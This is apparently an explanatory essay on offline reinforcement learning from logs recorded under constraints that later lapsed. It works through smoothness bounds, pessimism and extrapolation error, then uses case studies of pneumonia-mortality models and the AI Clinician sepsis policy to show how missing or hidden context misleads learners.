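Tighter bounds require an assumption. Khan and colleagues mainly study smoothness, which means that an action's average outcome changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two situations. Suppose the old rule forbade the action only in the 30% of cases, and that the nearest situations where experts used it are 0.1 away and had an average outcome of 0.7. With $L = 1$, the action's average outcome in the forbidden cases is between 0.6 and 0.8, and the new policy is worth between 0.74 and 0.80. With $L = 2$, the new policy is worth between 0.71 and 0.83.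 It is therefore at least as good as the old one unless outcomes change faster than $L = 2$ allows. Khan and colleagues recommend using the method this way, by starting from the decision, working out how much smoothness it requires, and asking whether that much is plausible.

They tested it on visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site had shown articles at random. They simulated a site that had withheld some articles from users who seemed unlikely to click, and then estimated the click rate of less restrictive policies. With $L = 1$, the intervals were between 73.5% and 91.5% narrower than the Manski bounds. The data can show that a value of $L$ is too small, but not that it is large enough, because outcomes may change faster where there is no data. Showing that $L$ is too small also needs a lot of data. On a yeast dataset, $L = 2$ was consistent with every sample of 4,000 cases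 but with only about a tenth of the samples of 10,000.

The method suits logs recorded under the old cap on buprenorphine patients. The clinician had to turn away the 101st patient, who may have closely resembled many of the hundred in treatment, so the log has good evidence about how the drug would have affected that patient.

A method that starts from the nearest case doesn't suit the boiler, because no operator chose a load above 60 at any level of demand. An analyst could instead estimate the result at 70 from those at 40, 50 and 60 by assuming that results vary smoothly with load. That assumption was false while the log was being recorded, because the cracked valve then in use was safe at 60 and dangerous above it.

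### Three ways to handle missing support

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three approaches to learning a policy from such a log: restricting the actions, filling in the missing rewards, and restricting the policy. The second has two versions. The table shows each one applied to the example.

| Approach | What happens to the forbidden action | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the actions | The learner may never use it | The old policy, worth 0.71 |
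| Fill in the worst reward | It counts as 0 | An estimate of 0.56, so the learner keeps the old policy |
| Fill in a predicted reward | It counts as the prediction, say 0.7 | An estimate of 0.77, so the learner adopts the new policy |
| Restrict the policy | The learner may use it in a limited share of cases, say 10% | A true value between 0.66 and 0.76 |

They tested these on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and on credit-card data. For the images, the action was to choose a class, and the reward was 1 if the choice was correct. They removed support by setting any probability below 0.01 in the logging policy to zero.

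Restricting the actions did poorly and improved least with more data. Sachdeva and colleagues suspect that it often removed the best action, as one would expect with a lapsed constraint. Restricting the policy did well on both datasets. The doubly robust method, which combines inverse-propensity weights with predicted rewards, also did well on both, but it got much worse when the prediction model received fewer inputs. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend restricting the policy because the user can set the limit and the method needs no prediction model.

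The boiler is a harder case than either dataset. In the datasets, a class name without support for one image would usually have had support for others, so the learner could generalise, but the valve ruled out every load above 60 on every day. A 10% limit would keep the damage small if a load of 100 turned out to be a bad choice, but it wouldn't help the learner choose between 90, 100 and 150.

### Extrapolation error

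A method that learns from sequences of decisions has a further problem, because one wrong guess can spread. Many such methods learn a function $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. They adjust it toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. The maximum covers every possible action $a'$, including those nobody tried. For these, $Q$ is whatever the neural network happens to predict. The maximum tends to pick out the predictions that are too high, and the next update passes the error back to earlier situations. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error.

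If steam output rises steadily between loads of 30 and 60, a network may extend the trend and predict that 120 is twice as good as 60. A learner that could try 120 would soon test this prediction, but a learner limited to a fixed log has no way to correct it. The prediction would happen to be about right for the repaired boiler, but the same learner would have recommended 120 just as strongly while the valve was cracked.

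Fujimoto and colleagues measured the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, two learners used the same algorithm and trained on the same data at the same time, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, a learner trained on a million steps from an expert. It soon began to take actions the expert never took, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task.

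Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains one network to propose actions like those in the log and uses $Q$ to choose only among these proposals and small variations on them. In every task, BCQ matched or beat the policy that produced the data. It can outdo the expert by combining the best recorded decisions. When they made the expert act at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions, BCQ did far better than the demonstrations. But on the boiler log, it would propose loads only up to 60 or slightly more.

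### Pessimism and the lapsed constraint

BCQ is one form of pessimism, the standard approach in offline reinforcement learning. A pessimistic method lowers its estimate of an action's value when the log contains little evidence about it:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \hat V(\text{next situation}) - \Gamma(s,a)$$

The penalty $\Gamma$ grows with the uncertainty and is commonly set proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the action appears in that situation. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty is exactly $1/\sqrt{n}$, and only the immediate reward matters. A load of 60 with an average reward of 0.60 over 10,000 entries scores $0.60 - 0.01 = 0.59$. A load of 100 would earn 0.95 with the new valve, but it has no entries, so the method gives it the lowest possible value. Eight trial days at that average would raise its score to $0.95 - 1/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.60$,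 enough to change the choice, but an offline learner cannot run them.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show that for a broad class of problems no method can do much better than a pessimistic one from the same log in the worst case. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the data cover well. The log does not cover the best policy for the new valve well, so the guarantee does not include it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the learner avoids regions with little data "even if the true value in those regions might be high".

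The proof by Jin and colleagues also assumes that the log comes from the environment where the policy will run. This is no longer true after the repair, and adding the missing actions to the old log would not make it true again. If an operator had once run the cracked boiler at 100 and caused an accident, the log would include a run at 100, but with the wrong result for the new valve.

Pessimism can even outweigh the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained standard offline methods on rewards that were all zero, random, or the negative of the true rewards. On many datasets the policies still performed well, in some cases better than policies trained on the true rewards. They explain this by proving that a sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves as if it had an extra rule against leaving the log's support. If everything in the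 log is sensible, following that rule is enough to do well.

Applied to the boiler, the result is less welcome. The operators chose from the feasible set $F_c(s)$, so every logged action lies inside it, and the learner chooses only among logged actions:

$$\text{supp}\,\mu(\cdot \mid s) \subseteq F_c(s)$$

The learner therefore stays within the old constraint $c$, although $c$ appears nowhere in its data. Doubling the reward for steam would not move it above 60. Li, Misra and colleagues similarly warn that even the right reward will not produce the right behaviour if the bias in the data conflicts with what the user wants.

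### When caution is right

Pessimism is reasonable here because the learner has no information that the valve was replaced. An action can be missing from a log because a constraint forbade it, because it was a bad idea, or because nobody thought of it. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that people who run real systems tend to exclude actions with poor results. Until somebody checks, the absence of loads above 60 is better evidence of danger than of a missed opportunity.

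The difference in stakes also favours caution. Suppose that running at 100 instead of 60 gains 40 units of steam if the valve is sound, and causes an accident costing 10,000 units if it is still cracked. With a probability $p$ that the crack is still there, the higher load pays only if

$$(1-p) \times 40 > p \times 10{,}000$$

which requires $p$ to be below about 0.4%. Someone who has read the maintenance record and inspected the valve could be that confident. A learner that has only the log could not.

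Pessimism has no way to distinguish between actions missing from the logs. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) makes this criticism of conservative Q-learning, a widely used pessimistic method. Some untried actions are the best ones, and a learner could infer this from related tasks, but the penalty does not explicitly separate them from harmful actions. For the boiler, an engineer could make the distinction by removing the penalty only for loads between 60 and 120, but the learner would still have no results for those loads.

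### Practising without the constraint

The most direct way to learn the results of these actions is to try them. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, run trials only on actions the log does not support and use the log for the rest. A plant could do the same with a short series of supervised runs between 60 and 120.

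A robot that has to learn a long sequence of movements needs many more trials and a reward to learn from. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, study this case, where a competent expert demonstrates a task through an interface that limits the available actions, such as a joystick that can move a robot arm along only one axis at a time. They write the expert's options in situation $s$ as $\mathcal{A}^e(s) \subseteq \mathcal{A}$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is everything the robot can do. This is the feasible set $F_c(s)$ in different notation, and the learner does not need to know which actions it contained.

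Earlier work had dropped the requirement that expert and learner share the same actions. Baram and Mannor (2019), in *Inspiration Learning through Preferences*, rewarded a learner for producing the same changes in its surroundings as the expert did. But a learner that reproduces every step of a slow demonstration will also be slow, so Li, Jain and colleagues keep only the expert's progress toward the goal.

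Their method trains a network $f(s)$ to estimate how close a situation is to the goal. In a demonstration of $T$ steps, the target at step $t$ is $\delta^{T-t}$, with $\delta$ slightly below 1. For $\delta = 0.95$, a situation 30 steps from the goal has a target of 0.21, and one 10 steps away has 0.60. The learner's reward for each step is the increase in proximity,

$$\hat R(s_t, s_{t+1}) = f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t)$$

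which does not depend on the action. Without discounting, these rewards would add up to the same total for any two routes between the same points, so the learner's preference for a quick route has to come from giving later rewards less weight.

An earlier version of this idea also trained $f$ toward zero in every situation the learner reached in practice. This stops the network from predicting high values for unfamiliar situations, but it also makes a shortcut look worthless. Li, Jain and colleagues therefore add two steps.

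The first estimates confidence by running $f$ several times on the same situation, each time with random parts of the network switched off, and measuring how much the answers vary. The method treats an answer as reliable if the variation is no greater than the largest found among the expert's own situations. Low variation does not guarantee that the answer is right.

The second step is interpolation. When the learner passes through two trusted situations in one attempt, the method assigns values to the situations between them by spacing their estimated remaining steps evenly. Suppose the learner leaves the demonstrated route 30 steps from the goal and rejoins it four steps later, 10 steps from the goal. The three situations in between count as 25, 20 and 15 steps away, with values of 0.28, 0.36 and 0.46. Each step of the shortcut is now rewarded as much as five steps of the demonstration.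 The method replaces most of these values with zero early in training and gradually phases this out.

### Results and requirements

The simplest test was a grid where the expert could move only up, down, left and right, while the learner could also move diagonally. The single demonstration took 32 steps, and the shortest possible route took 24. The method averaged 25.2 steps, and every other method averaged more than 32.

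In a continuous maze, the experts could use only a tenth of the available acceleration and took 264 steps on average. The full method took 100 to 105 steps across runs of the experiment. The earlier proximity method, which has no confidence estimates or interpolation, took 113, so most of the gain in the maze came from a reward that ignores actions. The full method reached the goal every time and always used accelerations beyond the experts' limit. Another imitation method also exceeded the limit at every step but succeeded in only 51% of attempts, so exceeding the limit did not by itself ensure success. The full method also finished fastest in two simulated tasks, picking up and pushing an object with an arm.

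Removing parts of the method or changing its settings showed where it is fragile:

- Without the masking, the learner trusted its early guesses too much and failed to complete the pick-up task.
- Adding a penalty for each step to the earlier proximity method did not close the gap. Depending on the size of the penalty, it took 111 to 119 steps in the maze, compared with 101 for the full method.
- Ten rounds of initial training on the demonstration, instead of two, raised the average in the grid to 33.5 steps, slightly worse than the expert.
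- A quarter of the maze demonstrations worked as well as all of them.

In the robot test, people steered a simulated WidowX arm with a game controller, one axis at a time, to grasp and lift a cube. The learner trained on 550 of these demonstrations, practised in the simulator, and then controlled a real arm. It finished the task in 12 seconds, while a behavioural clone took 100 seconds. The paper describes this as ten times faster, although the ratio is a little over eight.

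The method mainly requires that the task have a goal state, so that progress can be defined, and that the learner be allowed to practise. Bringing a cold boiler up to working pressure has a goal state, but meeting steam demand all day does not. Even for the cold boiler, the plant would be unlikely to let a learner practise on the real one, and a simulator would have to include the new valve, which the log does not describe. The method also assumes that the constraint caused the expert's slowness. If operators heat a boiler slowly to protect the metal, a learner rewarded for reaching pressure sooner would remove that precaution.

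### Using logs made without the constraint

Practice may be unnecessary if someone else has already worked without the constraint. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) addresses robot policies that inherit the slow pace of people operating a robot remotely. Training on only the fastest demonstrations, which were 1.5 times as fast as the average, sped up the policy by a factor of only 1.07. The paper's method instead learns a natural pace from people who performed similar movements with a handheld device, and uses it to speed up the remote demonstrations before training. The resulting policy stacked cups in 3.50 seconds instead of 6.02 and succeeded in 29 of 30 trials.

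One set of records can also cover actions that another lacks. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (2020) considers a log in which one batch of decisions chose among actions 1, 2 and 3 and the next among 1, 2 and 4, so the two batches together cover all four. Similarly, records from a second plant that always had a sound valve could supply the missing loads, if its boiler responds to them as the first plant's boiler now does. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, combine several such sources by working out which cause-and-effect relations hold at the new site, and apply pessimism to the remaining uncertainty. Their method requires a causal graph that marks where the sites may differ, so an engineer would still have to know that one plant's valve was cracked.

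## Treatment decisions in hospital records

Hospital records have several of these faults at once. Doctors act on what they see at the bedside without writing all of it down, and they seldom give treatments they expect to do harm. They also sometimes stop trying to prolong a patient's life, and the data may not label that change. Researchers have closely studied the consequences for predicting deaths from pneumonia and choosing drug doses for sepsis.

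### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. The idea was to predict each patient's risk of death and admit those at high risk. Cooper and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. They built each model from the initial findings on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others.

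One method in the project produced rules that people could read. It learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). This pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which reduced their risk of dying to below that of other patients. The project's doctors also thought that people with asthma notice breathing trouble earlier and seek care sooner, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

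A hospital that followed the rule would send asthmatic patients home and so end the care that had kept them alive. Suppose that 5% of them die with intensive care, 15% on an ordinary ward and 25% at home, and that hospitals sent 90% to intensive care and 10% to a ward. Their recorded death rate is then 6%, well below the 10.9% for all patients in the real data. The model is right about the old care and badly wrong about the new:

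$$p(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = 0.06, \qquad p(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma},\, do(\text{home})) = 0.25$$

Retraining on the new records would correct the error, but only after many deaths. The model would then predict a high risk for patients with asthma, so the hospital would go back to giving them intensive care. If it later retrained only on records from after that change, asthma would look protective again.

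The models received no information about the treatment that followed the initial findings. Adding intensive care as an input might have revealed why asthmatic patients did well, but even then the data would not have shown what happened to asthmatic patients treated at home. *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models* explains that the patients all came from a database of people admitted to 78 hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988.

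The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which scored 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On this scale, 1 means a perfect ranking of patients by risk and 0.5 means chance. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but it gives each input a single weight, so the team could correct the pattern by changing one number. Caruana and colleagues say that the team could also have corrected how the networks handled asthma, but worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns nobody knew about. For example, pregnancy might appear to lower risk because pregnant women receive aggressive treatment.

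Caruana and colleagues' own model adds up terms that each depend on one or two inputs, so a doctor can inspect every term as a graph. On another of the project's datasets, it scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect the same cause. A doctor can delete the terms for these conditions or redraw their graphs.

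This is a good safeguard against patterns that look wrong. It is weaker if treatment has merely made a dangerous condition look ordinary, because nothing in the graph would surprise a doctor. The log also doesn't show how high a redrawn graph should be. Deleting the asthma input and retraining may not fully remove the pattern, because the model could partly recover it from wheezing, another of its 46 inputs.

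### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ dysfunction. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning to find better doses from intensive-care records. Their system, the AI Clinician, has three main parts:

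- State: 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and treatment, summarised every four hours for up to 72 hours. A clustering algorithm sorted the summaries into 750 groups, each of which counts as one state.
- Action: one of five levels of fluid combined with one of five levels of vasopressor, which gives 25 actions.
- Reward: +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

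They estimated transition probabilities from how often each action led from one state to another. From these they calculated the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action, discounting later rewards only slightly ($\gamma = 0.99$). The policy takes the action with the highest value. To keep the policy close to known practice, they removed treatments that doctors had rarely used in a given state.

The training data came from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital. The test data covered 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. The outcome in the test data was survival to discharge, because survival at 90 days was not available. The estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' policy and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid on average and more vasopressor. Under its policy, patients would have received vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality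 was lowest among patients whose doses were close to those the AI Clinician recommended.

The estimate of 84.5 is suspiciously high. Without discounting by $\gamma$, a policy with that value would have a death rate of 7.75%, since $0.9225 \times 100 - 0.0775 \times 100 = 84.5$, and including $\gamma$ makes the implied rate even lower. The actual death rate in the test hospitals was 16.4%, so for the estimate to be right, better doses of two treatments would have to prevent more than half of all deaths.

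Patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations survived more often, but this is weak evidence that the recommendations improve survival. A patient who received far more fluid than recommended may have been sicker to begin with, as Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) point out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

The log also gave the learner some information that the experts had lacked. It lists laboratory results under the time when staff took the sample, so the AI Clinician could use some results before the doctors could have seen them, as Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge. This could make a doctor's reasonable decision look like a mistake.

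### Criticism of the evaluation

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, by Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues including Komorowski (2018), had already warned about such studies. It applied a similar design to 19,275 sepsis patients from the same Boston database, and the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest. Doctors treat these patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the aggressive treatments have poor recorded results. Because the log has no comparable patients who went untreated, the algorithm rated options that were rarely or never tried as ones that might be better.

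Another of their tests gave the learner fewer options than the doctors had. When it could decide only whether to intubate, it recommended intubation much more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared once it could also recommend fluids and vasopressors.

The policies also depended on arbitrary choices in preparing the data. Gottesman and colleagues clustered the patients' measurements into 100 groups, then repeated this from four other random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%.

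Evaluating a policy from the old records was unreliable too. The standard estimate relies on patients who happened to receive the whole recommended sequence of treatments. Suppose doctors follow the recommendation 60% of the time at each step, independently of earlier steps. Over 13 steps, the average length in this dataset, the share of patients with a complete match is

$$0.6^{13} \approx 0.0013$$

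or about five of the 3,855 patients in a test set of 20%. In the experiments, some estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of −100 to 100. One of the more stable methods favoured the learned policy over the doctors', but that advantage vanished with another.

Jeter and colleagues saw a warning sign in the AI Clinician paper's own results, where a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain that the estimate for the no-drug policy uses only patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They add that the same bias can't be inflating the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

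The reply rules out a simple preference for doing nothing, but it also concedes that the estimate can rank an absurd policy above the doctors' own because it scores each policy on different patients. A high score for the AI Clinician is therefore weak evidence that it would save lives.

Jeter and colleagues also trained their own policy, which recommended no treatment for one patient during hours when blood pressure was below the usual target of 65. Komorowski and colleagues reasonably object that this was a different model, trained on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and that a single patient proves little. They also find it odd that the doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with hardly any extra vasopressor, and suspect "external factors". If so, the data did not include the reason for this patient's treatment, and these databases may also lack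 the reasons for other patients' treatment.

Four-hour summaries can hide the reason for a treatment even when the hospital recorded it. Suppose a patient's hourly blood pressures are 75, 50, 70 and 75, and a doctor gives a vasopressor at the second reading. The average is 67.5, so the summary shows an acceptable pressure and a dose of vasopressor. Jeter and colleagues warn that a learner could infer from such entries that patients with normal pressure need the drug. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four-hour intervals are coarse and call them a compromise with the available data.

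Their reply calls the system "nowhere near ready" as a medical device and says that it needs prospective testing before clinical use.

### Checking recommendations against patients' notes

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from the published code and compared its predictions for individual patients with those patients' medical notes. They chose one patient for whom the recommended treatment was surprisingly aggressive and another for whom the predicted outcome was surprisingly good.

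The first patient was recovering well from heart surgery, and doctors were removing excess fluid. The system recommended restarting large doses of fluid and vasopressor, which would probably have increased the risk of fluid in the lungs. Doctors had most often given patients in this state very little fluid and no vasopressor, and 148 of the 161 patients treated that way survived. Only six others had received the recommended treatment, and all survived.

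Six survivals among six patients are very weak evidence that the treatment is better. If its true survival rate were the same as that of common practice, all six would survive with probability $(148/161)^6 \approx 0.60$. The learner ignored sample size, and six cases were enough to pass its filter for rare treatments.

Ji and colleagues then checked whether this happened elsewhere. In the 100 states where doctors had used the recommended action least often, they had used it an average of 6.4 times per state. The most common action in 99 of these states included no vasopressor, but the system recommended some in 87. The 100 states made up 26.2% of the training data, so the problem extended beyond one unusual patient.

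Rare treatments can therefore mislead the learner toward or away from aggressive treatment. Among patients who mostly recover, a few lucky cases can make an aggressive treatment look best. Gottesman and colleagues found that among the sickest patients, the poor results of aggressive treatment can make a rarely tried alternative look better.

The second patient had advanced lung cancer, which the state description did not include. In all five simulated courses, the patient survived to 90 days on the system's doses of fluid and vasopressor, although adjusting those doses could not have treated the cancer. The real patient moved to comfort care, which aims to relieve symptoms instead of prolonging life, 12 days after the recorded treatment sequence ended, and died shortly afterwards. In the log, the death therefore counted against earlier doses that had not caused it. Ji and colleagues suggest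 that comfort may already have been the goal during intensive care. This is uncertain because the decision was recorded later, so the omission of the cancer is the clearer fault in this case.

The comparison also exposed a data preparation error. Ji and colleagues' version cut off every patient's record after 20 time steps and attached the 90-day outcome at that point, as if the stay had ended there. The model therefore learned that patients could leave intensive care at any moment. Doctors normally wean patients off vasopressors before they leave, but 52.8% of simulated survivors left while still on them, compared with 4.9% in the training records.

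### When sicker patients share a state with healthier ones

Each state in these models groups similar measurements, but patients in the same state can still differ in ways that matter to a doctor. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) shows how these differences bias a learner against aggressive treatment. An invented state with 2,000 patients illustrates the mechanism.

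| Patients | Deaths with a high dose | Deaths with a low dose |
|---|---|---|
| In shock | 360 of 900 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Not in shock | 5 of 100 (5%) | 54 of 900 (6%) |
| All | 365 of 1,000 (36.5%) | 104 of 1,000 (10.4%) |

The high dose is better for both kinds of patient. A learner given only the bottom row will choose the low dose for everyone, because doctors gave the high dose mainly to patients who were already likely to die. Even if the log contains enough measurements to detect shock, it is hidden context because the clustering groups patients with and without shock together.

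Liu and colleagues' correction changes the measurements before clustering. Let $x$ contain a patient's measurements and the treatment of the previous 12 hours. Let $y$ contain the doctor's current action, the patient's final outcome and a label for the severity of the sepsis. A method called canonical correlation analysis looks for weights $u$ and $v$ that make the two sides as strongly related as possible:

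$$\max_{u,v}\; \text{corr}(u^\top x,\; v^\top y)$$

They keep the five best combinations of the inputs and cluster patients on those. Two patients then share a state if they are alike in the ways that predicted treatment and survival, and a difference in an irrelevant measurement no longer separates them.

On 21,189 intensive-care stays from the Boston database, the new states separated patients in shock from others more cleanly, though some mixing remained. Doctors' doses for the two groups were also more alike within a state, which suggests that the states captured more of what the doctors had considered. The method can recover a distinction that clustering blurred, but not one that was missing from $x$, such as how ill a patient looked.

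Even with the correction, the evaluation found no significant difference in value between the doctors' decisions and a policy of minimal treatment. It also rated 69.9% of the doctors' choices as worse than the system's, with 99% confidence. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, that confidence level covers only chance variation between samples, not bias in the data. They also note that the doctors' score may be too low because it assumes that doctors chose at random within each state, in the recorded proportions. A doctor who knew more than the state recorded would have given the high dose to the right patients.

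### Comfort care in the training data

Comfort care produces a pattern that is particularly misleading for a learner. Doctors normally increase treatment as shock gets worse, but they stop vasopressors for some of the sickest patients because survival is no longer the goal. The decision may be right for those patients, but data that don't record the change of goal show only that very ill patients received less treatment.

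Komorowski and colleagues tried to remove such cases by excluding patients who had received vasopressors, had stopped them by the end of data collection, and had died within 24 hours of that point. This filter misses anyone who died later and anyone who never received a vasopressor. It could also remove a patient whose doctors were still trying to prolong life.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) tests two models for signs of this problem. The first predicts the doctors' next dose from the patient's measurements, earlier doses and a measure of the results still to come. The second doesn't receive earlier doses, and its training includes conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method. The first looked better on the usual measures, with a lower average squared error in predicting doctors' doses (0.0098 against 0.0742)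 and a higher estimated value (65.29 against 63.43).

They then varied the patients' lactate, a substance in the blood that rises in severe shock, across 15 levels from low to very high. They kept all other inputs the same and recorded the average treatment each model recommended. Guidelines call for more treatment as lactate rises. The second model increased treatment by about 10% over the range. The first reduced it by about 15% at moderately high levels and only partly restored it at the highest. The measure combined fluids and vasopressors, so it doesn't show which of them fell.

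Another test lowered blood pressure, either alone or together with a faster heart rate and higher lactate. The second model raised the vasopressor dose more steeply when all three signs got worse, while the first responded almost identically in both cases. On a newer database from the same hospital, the first model recommended less vasopressor when all three signs were bad than when only blood pressure was low.

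This is strong evidence that a model can predict doctors' doses accurately and still respond to illness in the wrong direction. The evidence that comfort care caused the wrong response is weaker, because the data had no labels for the goal of care and Ren and Liao could not compare training with and without comfort-care patients. Their data preparation follows that of Komorowski and colleagues. If it included the same filter, either the filter missed many of these patients or comfort care is only part of the explanation.

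Changed practice is another possible cause, because the training records date from 2001 to 2012, while the guidelines used to judge the models date from 2021. Older habits might explain a weak response to lactate, but would hardly explain a reversed one. The models could also have learned to copy earlier doses, as in the copycat problem, and this may have contributed, although copying alone would produce no response to lactate rather than a reversed one.

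It is also unclear which part of the second model helped. Ren and Liao weight each recorded dose by the inverse of its estimated probability, so common patterns count for less. But if most doctors continue treating patients in a given condition, withdrawal is the rare choice, and this weighting would increase its influence. The lactate results come from one training run per model, and Ren and Liao say variation between runs needs further study.

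### The state of the method in 2026

Some recent work tries to correct for hidden context directly. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses medical records as an example of decisions based on unrecorded symptoms and intuition. Its method estimates rewards using proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about the missing context. Liao and colleagues list comfort-care withdrawal among the reasons for combining data from several sources. Both approaches need variables related to the hidden fact, and a hospital table with no trace of the decision to stop treatment would lack them.

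Other work focuses on the goal that models are trained for. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, trained models on 47,144 stays, some to reduce pain alone and others to reduce both pain and deaths in the 30 days after discharge. They conclude that including the later deaths could be critical for learning safer policies. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses clinical notes to learn what treatment should aim for. The notes are a promising source because Ji and colleagues found the decision to move to comfort care there and not in the table of doses.

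If hospitals adopt these systems, the systems will also affect the records used to train later ones, because a dose chosen after reading AI advice is no longer independent evidence of what the doctor thought best. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) study part of this effect in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*.

In August 2026, Ren and Liao still described clinical deployment as "far from reality". They regard their tests as a way to reject unsafe policies, and say a policy that passes still needs a prospective clinical study. Such a study would follow new patients and could measure what happens when doctors use the policy's advice, which neither the Boston records nor the 1980s pneumonia data can show.

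## Finding out which constraints have lapsed

A hospital that trains a system on its own records has to decide how far back to go. Chen, Goldstein and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions*, studied this choice with a program that suggests hospital orders. The program counts how often diagnoses, tests and drugs occur within 24 hours of each other in a patient's record. It then uses data from a new patient's first four hours at Stanford University Hospital to rank the orders that doctors are likely to place over the next day.

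In a 2017 follow-up, much the same team predicted 2013 orders using data from different earlier periods. One month of data from 2012 worked better than twelve months from 2009.

| Source of the suggestions | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of 2012 data | 0.91 | 27% | 52% |
| Twelve months of 2009 data | 0.88 | 22% | 43% |
| Order sets written by people | 0.81 | 16% | 35% |

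AUC is a ranking score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Precision is the share of suggested orders that doctors placed, and recall is the share of doctors' orders that were suggested.

Even the 2009 model beat the order sets, but the test favours the model because it measures agreement with what doctors ordered, and order sets list what their writers think doctors should order. Chen and colleagues warn that common orders aren't necessarily good.

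Recent data helped most with uncommon orders. In the 2016 paper, the program's top ten suggestions scored 2.4% with 2009 data and 13.4% with 2012 data on a version of recall that gives these orders extra weight.

### Weighting records by age

Training on all four years, 2009 to 2012, did no better than training on 2012 alone, unless older records counted for less. The usual way to arrange this is to give each record the weight

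$$w = 2^{-\text{age}/h}$$

where $h$ is the half-life, the time in which a record loses half its weight. The best half-life was about four months. A year-old record then has a weight of $2^{-12/4} = 1/8$, and a four-year-old one has a weight of 1/4,096. If a hospital produces the same number of records every month, everything older than a year makes up only an eighth of the total weight. The whole archive counts for about as much as six months of new records.

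A very short half-life is a mistake too. *A temporal-evolving adaptive learning framework with integrated explainable AI* (2026) uses the same rule in the form $e^{-\lambda \cdot \text{age}}$, with $\lambda = \ln 2 / h$ for half-life $h$, and reports that training on only the newest record did worse than weighting records with a moderate $\lambda$.

An engineer can choose the half-life by testing which one best predicts the latest stretch of the log. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) supports this approach. It compares language models trained on all web text up to a cutoff with models trained on only the last five years of that text. The models trained on recent text were usually better at predicting the next year's web pages and medical papers, but had no clear advantage on scientific preprints. The latest yearly test identified the better of the two models in 97% of cases.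 However, such a test finds the half-life that best predicts what people will do, and they may still follow an obsolete rule.

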